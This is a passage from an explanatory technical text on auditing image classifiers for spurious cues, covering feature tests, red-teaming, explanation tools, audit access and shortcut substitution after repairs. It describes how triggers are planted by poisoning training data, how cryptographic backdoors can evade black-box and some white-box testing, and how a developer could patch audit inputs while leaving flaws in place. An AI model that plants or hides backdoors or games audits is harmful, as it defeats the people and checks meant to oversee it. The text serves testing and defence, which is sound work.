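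The same problem can look different depending on the method. Suppose the hospital's X-ray classifier relies on chest drains. A feature test would show that adding a drain raises its score. A red-teamer might find an X-ray that the classifier gets badly wrong without learning why, and a heatmap of that X-ray might highlight the area around the drain. An auditor might report only that the classifier misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men.

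| Method | Access needed | Failures found | Failures missed | Claim it supports | Strongest case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tests | Inputs and outputs, preferably with scores | Reliance on a named cue | Cues nobody has named | This cue changes the output by this much on inputs like these | A controlled edit separates cause from correlation |
| Red-teaming | Inputs and outputs for manual work, gradients for the strongest automated attacks | Any failure, including ones nobody predicted | Failures the search doesn't reach, and often the cause of those it does | At least one failure exists | A single example proves the point |
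| Explanation tools | Usually weights and gradients, sometimes training data | Candidate cues, especially visible ones | Diffuse cues such as blur | The model may respond to this | Some can suggest cues that no available example contradicts |
| Audits | Outputs at least, often records of use as well | Breaches of the standard | Problems outside the standard, and the cause of a breach | The system met or failed this standard on this data | The verdict has consequences for the developer |

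### Red-teaming with synthesised images

Red-teamers can build inputs by hand or with an algorithm. Feature synthesis tools adjust an image until the classifier strongly predicts a chosen class. If the result looks like a fork, forks may be a cue for that class. These tools are useful mainly because they can reveal a cue even if the tester has no images that contain it.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured how well this works by planting 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They relabelled training images that contained a trigger as an unrelated class, then trained the network further so that the trigger would make it predict that class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary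 objects, such as forks, that already appeared in some of the photographs. After this training, patches and styles produced the planted class 82% to 100% of the time, and objects 31% to 43% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

They then ran nine synthesis tools, seven existing and two new, and showed people each tool's ten best images for a trigger. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 people each saw images from a different tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine. On average, no single tool let people pick the right trigger more than half the time. The group that saw all the images did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

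No tool worked for the style triggers, even though they changed the network's prediction almost every time. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no such weakness. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants set a new record, but the organisers still found it difficult to help people identify triggers reliably.

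Natural spurious features may be harder to find than planted ones because, as Casper and colleagues point out, planting tends to create an unusually strong association. A rough calculation for the fork supports this. The researchers relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each object trigger, or about 870 of ImageNet's 1.3 million. They relabelled the fork images as "cicada", a class with about 1,300 images of its own, so about 40% of the images labelled "cicada" would have contained a fork. By comparison, bird feeders are fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird images.

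The task was also easier than real red-teaming because the tools were aimed at the right class from the start and people chose from only eight options, all easy to recognise. A red-teamer testing a deployed classifier might have to search 1,000 classes with no evidence that any of them has a problem.

Natural cues can be easier to guess than these triggers, which the researchers paired with classes at random. Nobody could have guessed that the model would link forks with cicadas, but someone who has seen photographs of hummingbirds might well guess that it links them with bird feeders.

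Even a successful search leaves the cause uncertain, because a synthesised image may look like a fork to a person while the network responds to some finer pattern in it. One of the two new tools, SNAFUE, reduces this problem by searching natural images for pieces that affect the network in the same way as the synthesised ones. A tester could then paste real forks into photographs, with spoons as a control, and compare how often each changes the prediction.

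### Whether explanation tools reveal an unknown cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation tools on models whose reliance on a spurious cue they already knew. They trained image classifiers on data in which every image of one class had a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They used the spurious score described earlier to select models that clearly relied on the cue, and compared these with models that did not. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds.

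The study tested three kinds of explanation tool. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the pixels that seem to matter to a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, heatmaps and concept activation could both detect the tag and the stripe, but neither reliably detected the blur. To imitate a tester who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared explanations of images that lacked it. Concept activation scores, for instance, did not differ significantly between defective and sound models unless the researchers tested the spurious concept itself. This is a serious limit, because a tester who already knows the cue could simply edit it.

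Heatmaps also gave false alarms, so a bright spot over a tag is poor evidence that a model relies on it. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap matched one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For bone age, the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 on sound models. For dog breeds, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, respectively. With the simplest method, the sound model scored slightly higher than the model that relied on the tag (0.76 compared with 0.71).

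One possible reason is that heatmaps partly trace edges, and a tag has sharp edges. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on images containing their planted patches. Most of the tools did not reliably locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

#### What 200 users decided

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median answers.

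| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the defective model. The explanations were of some use, because people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated it a point below the sound model, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But even with explanations, the defective model's median rating was 3, which would not stop a deployment. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave it a 2.

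#### A contrary result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which learned to tell from an explanation whether the model being explained relied on a spurious cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each.

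The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise. The second classifier, working from heatmaps, was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even when the images lacked the cue and came from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong in those heatmaps.

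This result doesn't contradict the user study, because it shows what a trained classifier can extract rather than what people notice. The second classifier also learned from 140 models with known answers about the cue it was looking for. A hospital with one deployed product and no suspected cue has no such set of models to train on. The result is a reason to build better tools for reading explanations, but it doesn't make current heatmaps more trustworthy for testers.

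### White-box methods published in 2026

Newer white-box methods try to avoid both weaknesses, the need to know the cue and the unreliable heatmap.

#### BEE: naming cues from a classifier's weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) presents BEE, a method that searches a classifier's weights for cues. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in the same space. BEE puts a simple classifier on top of this model and sets each class's initial weights to the representation of its name, such as "fire truck". Training on images then moves those weights towards whatever helps the classifier predict the label, including spurious features.

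To name these features, BEE takes words and phrases from automatic captions of the training images and removes those related to any class. It then scores each remaining concept for each class:

score = similarity to this class's weights − lowest similarity to any class's weights

Suppose "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to the weights for "fire truck" and −0.05 to those of the class it matches least. Its score is 0.35. A general word such as "outdoors", with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, would score only 0.05. (These figures are invented.)

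This method does not need counterexamples, whereas a search through the classifier's mistakes does. Even if every fireman in the data appeared beside a fire truck, the weights would still have moved towards "firemen".

Păduraru and colleagues tested some of BEE's suggestions on generated images, 1,000 for each description, and confirmed by hand that the images matched the descriptions. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every image that showed one alone. When firemen were also present, it recognised the bird in 5.3% of images and predicted "fire truck" in 93.4%, although no fire truck was visible. The recognition rate also fell for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without CLIP, from 100% to 30.1%, but only to 81.5% for a newer network called Swin-B.

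The predicted class matters here as much as the drop in accuracy. Adding firemen crowds the scene and may make the bird smaller, and the researchers report no control such as farmers beside a peafowl. But crowding alone would hardly explain why nearly all the errors were "fire truck". The evidence is weaker for their example of a Bernese mountain dog near shrimp and pasta. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of predictions were "American lobster", the class that BEE had linked to shrimp. The remaining 52.2% were spread across other classes, so much of the drop could have come from the food, the table or the composition.

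BEE also works on text. In notes from chest examinations, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note lowered the classifier's detection rate for real findings by 2.2 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the one for firemen, but missing real findings is dangerous.

BEE can only suggest concepts that appear in its captions or texts, so it would miss magnet strength in the breast scans. It also examines a simple classifier on a fixed network, and that classifier may differ from the deployed one. Earlier experiments on text showed that feature rankings from such simple classifiers are a poor guide to which features fully fine-tuned classifiers use. The ResNet-50 result is some evidence that BEE's suggestions carry over anyway, at least for images.

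#### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a vision transformer can process an image with some patches left out, which avoids the false reactions to masking described earlier. Their models divide each image into 196 patches. The researchers remove one patch at a time and record the patch's influence, which is how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then compare patches inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object:

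maximum index = largest influence outside the box ÷ largest influence inside it

An index above 1 is treated as a sign of reliance on spurious features. High values drew attention to watermarks on some ImageNet photographs. In a case study on mammograms, some high values showed that the model responded to fat tissue outside the breast.

The index also differed between three models with the same design but different training, a difference that ordinary accuracy would not reveal. On photographs that all three classified correctly, it averaged 0.35 for a model trained by a method called DINO, 0.64 for one trained on labels in the usual way, and 0.68 for one trained to fill in missing parts of images.

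However, the index is hard to interpret for small objects. If influence were spread at random, the most influential patch would lie outside the box 90% of the time for an object that covers 20 of the 196 patches, and 23% of the time for one that covers 150. Ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks were among the classes with the highest index, which could reflect reliance on the surroundings, the small size of the boxes or both. Kang and colleagues also report a higher index for misclassified photographs, but for two of the three models the difference reversed when the object covered more than 80 patches.

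Removing one patch at a time can also miss a cue that covers many patches, such as a bird feeder, because the rest of it stays visible. The box is also only a proxy for the core feature, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known spurious features. An influential patch is therefore a good place to try an edit, but the edit is still needed to find out what the model is responding to.

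### Why an error gap does not identify a feature

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. They used 1,270 images of officials from three Nordic and three African countries (*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, 2021). Using only the products' outputs, they showed that accuracy was higher for men than for women and for lighter faces than for darker ones, and lowest for darker-skinned women.

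In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested whether the products responded badly to dark skin itself. They changed the skin colour in face images while trying to keep everything else fixed, and this had little effect on the classification. They also cropped out the hair and concluded that hair length was not responsible either. Lip and eye makeup, however, was a strong predictor that a face would be classified as female.

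These results don't establish what caused the gap in the commercial products. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) notes that the skin-colour experiment used an open-source network, which may have relied on different features. The researchers who ran it also worked at IBM, which made one of the audited products. A gap can also arise without a spurious feature. If a classifier saw too few darker-skinned women in training to learn their faces well, no single edit would remove the problem.

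An invented example from the hospital shows how a gap can hide its cause. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs when a chest drain is visible and 55% when it isn't, for men and women alike. If 70% of the men with a collapsed lung have a drain and 45% of the women do, then it finds:

men: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 55% = 83%

women: 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 55% = 73%

An auditor would report a gap of 10 percentage points between the sexes, although the patient's sex has no effect on the output. The gap would disappear if the auditor compared men and women with the same drain status, and adding drains to matched X-rays would confirm the cause. The audit result would still be correct and important, because women would be getting worse care. But adding more X-rays of women to the training data might not fix the gap.

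Audit rules do not always require anyone to look for the cause of a disparity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses New York City's Local Law 144 as its main example. The law, which took effect in 2023, requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The auditor must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using records of the software's past use unless there are too few. The auditor may investigate further but doesn't have to. Past records come from ordinary use, so they may contain few or no cases in which a spurious cue points to the wrong answer.

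### How much access auditors need

The hospital can run a feature test with black-box access alone. Whether that is enough for an audit is a matter of dispute. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it isn't, for several reasons:

- No one can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures.
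- The auditor sees only the whole system and can't examine an input filter, for example, separately from the model behind it.
- A developer who knows the test inputs can correct the outputs for those inputs and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- A wrong output does little to show how to repair the model.

White-box access would let auditors use gradients to search for failures and examine the classifier's internal activity directly. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This may be the most valuable kind of access for finding spurious features, since a list of hospitals and scanners can suggest cues that nobody would guess from the classifier's outputs.

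They claim a little too much for white-box methods in one example, where an auditor wants to know whether a language model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. They say that if no probe can read the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence against the behaviour than any set of test conversations. A failed probe is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the model lacks the information or doesn't use it. In the object-counting experiment described earlier, a probe did poorly at positions where replacing the activity changed the answer.

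Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum for every audit, mainly because it provides evidence about the actual system. The same training data or code can produce many different models, as the earlier experiments with random seeds showed, so auditors cannot establish how the deployed model behaves by inspecting either one. With black-box access, they can also test situations that have not arisen yet and reuse the same test after the developer changes the model. Because the test exposes no weights or private data, a company has less reason to refuse it.

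Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show how to correct a fault, and that some audits need more access. But they doubt that auditors often need access to everything, since a test tailored to one company's internals is hard to apply to another's. They have the stronger case when the question is whether a named cue changes the output, because testers can answer that from the outputs alone. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when testers are looking for cues nobody has named. White-box tools are imperfect at finding these, but testers who see only outputs have fewer ways to look.

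#### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur also show that an audit's result can depend on its starting assumption. Suppose a standard limits the net effect of adding a chest drain to 3 percentage points. An auditor tests 100 matched pairs, of which 9 move into "collapsed lung" and 4 move out. The net effect is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 12.

If the auditor presumes that the classifier complies, the evidence is too weak to reject that presumption, and the classifier passes. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer has to show that the effect is below 3 points, and the classifier fails on the same data. A developer benefits from providing as little data as possible when the auditor presumes compliance, but has a reason to provide more when the presumption is reversed. New York's law calls for "statistically significant" results without stating which presumption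 applies. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance and the software does comply, no amount of data will reliably produce a significant result.

#### What access auditors get

According to Casper and colleagues, outside audits of the leading AI systems had, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, used black-box access and limited documentation. Journalists and researchers who audit a product without the company's cooperation typically have even less access and documentation. The 2026 studies described earlier judged commercial medical X-ray products by their outputs.

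Fear of leaks is one obstacle to deeper access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers without receiving the weights, or work on site in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They also suggest confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Running analyses on the developer's servers would be enough for removing patches from a vision transformer, since the auditor needs only the resulting probabilities.

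### Combining the methods

The best order is to start with the methods that suggest cues, then test those cues, and then do the audit. Documentation and training data come first because they take little effort to search and can reveal cues that people can't see. Explanation tools and red-teaming can then suggest more cues. A tester with only black-box access can run the white-box tools on a similar open model.

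Feature tests should follow explanation tools because they can remove the tools' false alarms. Suppose there are 100 possible cues and the classifier relies on 5 of them. An explanation tool that flags 80% of the real cues and 30% of the others would flag 4 real cues and about 28 false ones. If the two methods make independent errors, a feature test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would then confirm about 3 of the real cues and between 1 and 2 false ones. Running the feature test on all 100 cues would confirm 4 real ones and about 5 false ones, but the tester would have to build three times as many sets of inputs. Screening with the tool first therefore saves a lot of work and leaves fewer false cues, but misses roughly one more real cue. If missing a cue could do serious harm, the tester should run the feature test on it even if the tool doesn't flag it.

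A heatmap is more useful before a feature test than after it. Once the test has measured a cue's effect, a heatmap adds little, unless a developer wants to repair the model and needs to know where inside it the cue acts.

Red-teaming is worth repeating after a repair. A model that no longer relies on chest drains may rely more on another cue, which may not be on the list made for the old version. Finding the cause of each new failure then requires its own matched pairs and placebo edits.

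The audit comes last because its results should apply to the version used on patients. By then the auditor also knows which cues matter, so the standard can limit their effects as well as the error rates for each group. The auditor should use inputs that the developer has not seen. If the audit finds a gap between groups that no known cue explains, the next features to test are those that differ between the groups.

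## What the results say about untested failures

A feature test uses a few hundred inputs, while a deployed classifier may process millions. What a tester can infer about the untested inputs depends on whether the test found a problem.

### Predicting errors from a confirmed reliance

If the hospital has confirmed that its X-ray classifier relies on chest drains, it can predict that the classifier will raise more false alarms on new X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung. In the invented results from earlier, adding a drain moved 15.3% of the X-rays labelled "no collapsed lung" into the other class, and adding a wire moved 3.0%. Subtracting the two gives about 12% as a fair estimate of the effect of the drain itself. If the classifier gives a false alarm for 5% of patients with neither a collapsed lung nor a drain, it should give one for about 16% of those with a drain but no collapsed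 lung (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12).

The hospital can check this prediction on X-rays from its archive. If the false-alarm rate is much lower than 16%, the pasted drains were probably more prominent than real ones. If it is much higher, another cue probably accompanies real drains, such as the look of X-rays taken with a portable machine.

Turning the result into an error rate in use also requires the frequency of the misleading cue:

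extra errors per 1,000 inputs = inputs per 1,000 on which the cue misleads × rise in the error rate on those inputs

The hospital estimated earlier that 10 in every 1,000 X-rays show a drain without a collapsed lung. The rise is about 11 percentage points, so reliance on drains causes about 1.1 extra false alarms per 1,000 X-rays, or 57 a year if the hospital takes 50,000.

This figure does not include missed collapsed lungs, which are the more serious error. Another 15 in every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung without a drain, and adding drains to images does not show how many of those the classifier misses. To estimate that, the tester has to remove drains from X-rays of collapsed lungs. If the classifier changed 20% of its correct labels after removal, it would miss about 3 of the 15 because they have no drain. Both estimates apply only to the classifier version and threshold tested,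 and to patients and drains like those in the test.

Ordinary test data occasionally provides such a check by accident. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the validation images of cartons do. A ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those validation images correctly, compared with 76% across all classes. To test whether cartons were simply hard to recognise, the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, an increase that the watermark could not have caused merely by obscuring part of each image.

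Accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but this is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the watermark, because the watermark also covers part of each object. The average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, so the shortcut caused some of the errors. Finding out how many would require repeating the test with a different mark of the same size.

### When a test finds nothing

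A test that finds no failures can still put an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs at random from those the classifier receives, and none produces a failure. Most classifiers make some errors, so "failure" has to mean a particular serious kind, such as missing a large collapsed lung. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

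*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trials, that is 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends flexibility in choosing the confidence level for small medical trials, where 95% may not be right.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, where the limit is often much weaker. If 20 of the hospital's 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and the classifier detects all 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. (The approximation gives 15%, but it is slightly too high for so few trials.)

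*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the same question applies to classifiers. If radiologists notice only 80% of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 1,000 trials rises from 0.3% to about 0.38% (0.3%/0.8).

The limit also does little to rule out a rare cue. Suppose a cue always causes an error but appears in only one input in 10,000. The chance that it appears in none of 3,000 random trials is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%.

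| Random trials without a failure | 95% limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing the rare cue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The limit of 0.1% for 3,000 trials is correct, because the cue causes errors in only 0.01% of inputs. But a system that processes 10 million inputs a year would make 1,000 of these errors. The limit also applies only to the population that the tester sampled, so if a change in equipment made the cue appear in one input in 100, the error rate would rise to 1%, ten times the limit.

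A tester who has thought of the cue can find the problem with a single constructed input, however rare the cue is in use. Even if the cue caused an error only 15% of the time, 20 constructed inputs would have a 96% chance of producing at least one error. Feature tests measure the effect of one cue whatever its frequency, so they complement random trials, which put an upper bound on the total rate of failures from all causes in current use.

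A classifier may rely on a feature even when a test of that feature finds nothing. If covering the "urgent" stamp with a grey rectangle changes none of 100 labels, the rule of three puts the flip rate below 3% for similar images. But the stamp may matter when another cue is missing. If either a drain or a stamp is enough for the label "collapsed lung", covering the stamp changes nothing on X-rays that also show a drain. The SAIA agent found both cues in only 20% of classifiers where either cue was enough.

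### Why testers cannot cover every cue

Cues can act in combination, so a tester with a complete list of them would still have too much to test. Twenty yes-or-no cues form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations overall. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 5-point effect takes 406 matched pairs of images. Testing every pair of cues would therefore take about 77,000 matched pairs of images, and testing every triple about 463,000.

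Changing several cues in each input reduces the number of inputs needed. Eight well-chosen inputs can cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of 20 cues. That would reveal a pair that always causes an error, but not one that causes an error 5% of the time. Larger combinations and cues that are not on the list would remain untested.

The failures already found can help to estimate how many remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this during their wartime codebreaking. A tester collects failures, sorts them by kind and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once:

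chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ failures collected

To see why, we can set aside one failure at a time and check whether its kind appears among the rest. The failure is new only if its kind occurred once, so the share of failures whose kind occurred once estimates how often a further failure would be of a new kind.

Suppose the hospital collects 200 failures, and 12 kinds of failure appear only once among them. Then about 12/200 = 6% of future failures would be of kinds the hospital has not seen. If the classifier fails on 4% of X-rays, these unseen kinds would affect about 0.24% of all X-rays. The hospital would need to label about 5,000 X-rays to collect those 200 failures.

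The Good–Turing estimate needs inputs drawn randomly and independently from the population of interest. Failures from red-teaming or from conflict inputs do not qualify, because the tester chose where to look. A red-teamer who keeps producing variants of one successful attack will collect few kinds of failure that occur only once, and the estimate will be far too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures, since splitting "misled by a drain" by type of drain can create more kinds with one example each.

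Even with good data, the estimate gives only the combined frequency of unseen kinds of failure, not what they are or how much harm they do. If the "urgent" stamps disappear next year, failures of that kind may become common, though they hardly contributed to this year's estimate. The method is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep searching current data than for predicting failures after the data changes.

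### How a repair can strengthen another shortcut

Some untested failures arise because a developer has corrected a known one. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures with two spurious cues. Each picture shows a car in the centre, and the cues are the background and an object on the right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two cues are independent given the type of car, so both match it in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

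The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then tried methods meant to reduce its reliance on shortcuts. One of these, group DRO, gives groups of pictures on which the network does badly more weight during training. It requires a group label for each picture, so the researchers supplied labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows accuracy calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

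| Training method | Training mix | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

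With background labels, accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on pictures with mismatched backgrounds but fell by 17.3 points on pictures with mismatched objects. With object labels, the reverse happened. Three other methods that used labels for one cue also increased the accuracy gap for the other. Testing only pictures with both cues mismatched would have missed this, because accuracy on those improved.

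Adding a third cue to the two-cue example from the first section shows why this can happen. The core cue has a weight of 2.20, and the background and object each have a weight of 2.94. When only the object is misleading, the score is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, so the classifier is right. If a repair removes the background cue, the score becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75, and the classifier is wrong. Its weight on the object has not changed, but the background no longer offsets the object's effect. In a real network, the repair may also increase the object's weight. A tester who can see scores can separate the two explanations by measuring how much changing the object shifts the log-odds before and after the repair.

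Whether the repair helps depends on which correlation fails in use. Calculations from the group accuracies show that group DRO with background labels would lower the error rate from 10.9% to 7.2% if half the backgrounds became mismatched while objects stayed as they were in training. It would raise the error rate from 9.1% to 17.4% if half the objects became mismatched instead.

Methods that infer the shortcut without labels had a similar problem because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. One method, JTT, uses a partly trained network's mistakes to choose which pictures to give more weight. With the network from the first pass, the accuracy gap for backgrounds shrank from 15.3 to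 8.1 points, but the gap for objects grew from 11.2 to 13.3. With the network from the second pass, the object gap shrank to 5.3 points, but the background gap grew to 23.3.

The evidence from ImageNet is less convincing. Li and colleagues measured reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds, and counted any increase as an amplified shortcut. Training on restyled images to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase amounts to three images. Many of the other increases were only a few per cent of the original gap. However, the watermark affected all the models tested, including versions of CLIP. It raised their carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points.

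The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut and learns how much to rely on each layer for a given image. It reduced both gaps in UrbanCars, but someone has to list the shortcut types first, so it offers no assurance about any type left off the list.

#### Reward models

A similar substitution occurs when developers correct a reward model, which scores a language model's responses during training. Reward models often favour long responses, so developers may subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty, with four random seeds for each setting.

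With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes. Substitution may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because a model that writes less may also leave out reasoning it needs.

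Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a tester cannot always use scores on a fixed set of responses to tell a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They constructed four cases that give identical results on the fixed set but lead to different outcomes once a language model trains on the repaired reward. The tester has to examine the trained model's outputs, including features the repair did not target. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success in this sense.

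One of their checks shows how a summary figure can mislead. When responses to all prompts were pooled, a published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newest models tended to give shorter responses higher rewards after the correction, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

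The proof concerns models trained on a reward, so it does not apply directly to an X-ray classifier. The practical lesson still applies, because testing only the repaired cue cannot show what the classifier uses instead.

#### What to retest

A repaired classifier is a new classifier. Retraining can also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the repair, since training is often underspecified. The tester should therefore retest:

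- the repaired cue, with new inputs that the developer has not used for training
- every other cue on the list, including those that had no effect before
- combinations in which two or more cues are misleading
- ordinary accuracy for each class, and the response to placebo edits
- a fresh random sample from current use, to look for new kinds of failure

For the hospital, this means testing contrast and sharpness again after the classifier is repaired to stop relying on chest drains, even if neither had much effect the first time, because the drain may have outweighed them. Lamparth and colleagues note that even a thorough retest can rule out a switch to another feature only if it measures that feature.

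### Flaws that someone hides on purpose

The failures discussed so far were accidental. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's output when someone who knows a secret key slightly alters the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that black-box testing cannot always detect such a backdoor.

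Their theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, a developer can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure, and no efficient algorithm that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish the result from the original. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, so the backdoored version passes every practical test that the original passes.

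Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some simple kinds of network, under other cryptographic assumptions, even a tester with the weights and training data cannot efficiently detect the backdoor. White-box access may still help with networks this result does not cover.

The theorem does not imply that natural shortcuts are also computationally infeasible to find. The backdoor is undetectable because its designer made the inputs that trigger it almost impossible to find without the key. A classifier learns a natural shortcut from a cue that occurs in the training data often enough to help predict the label. The cue therefore appears in real images, and anyone can trigger the shortcut without a key. Natural shortcuts can still be hard to find because people overlook them, as with magnet strength in the breast scans.

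The theorem matters when a buyer does not trust the developer. Feature tests can show that the hospital's classifier relies on drains, but they cannot rule out sabotage. Further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make one that survives it. They suggest adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the classifier's outputs, which works without detecting the backdoor. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the secret change to the input that triggers it, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

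### Whether ordinary accuracy is a guide

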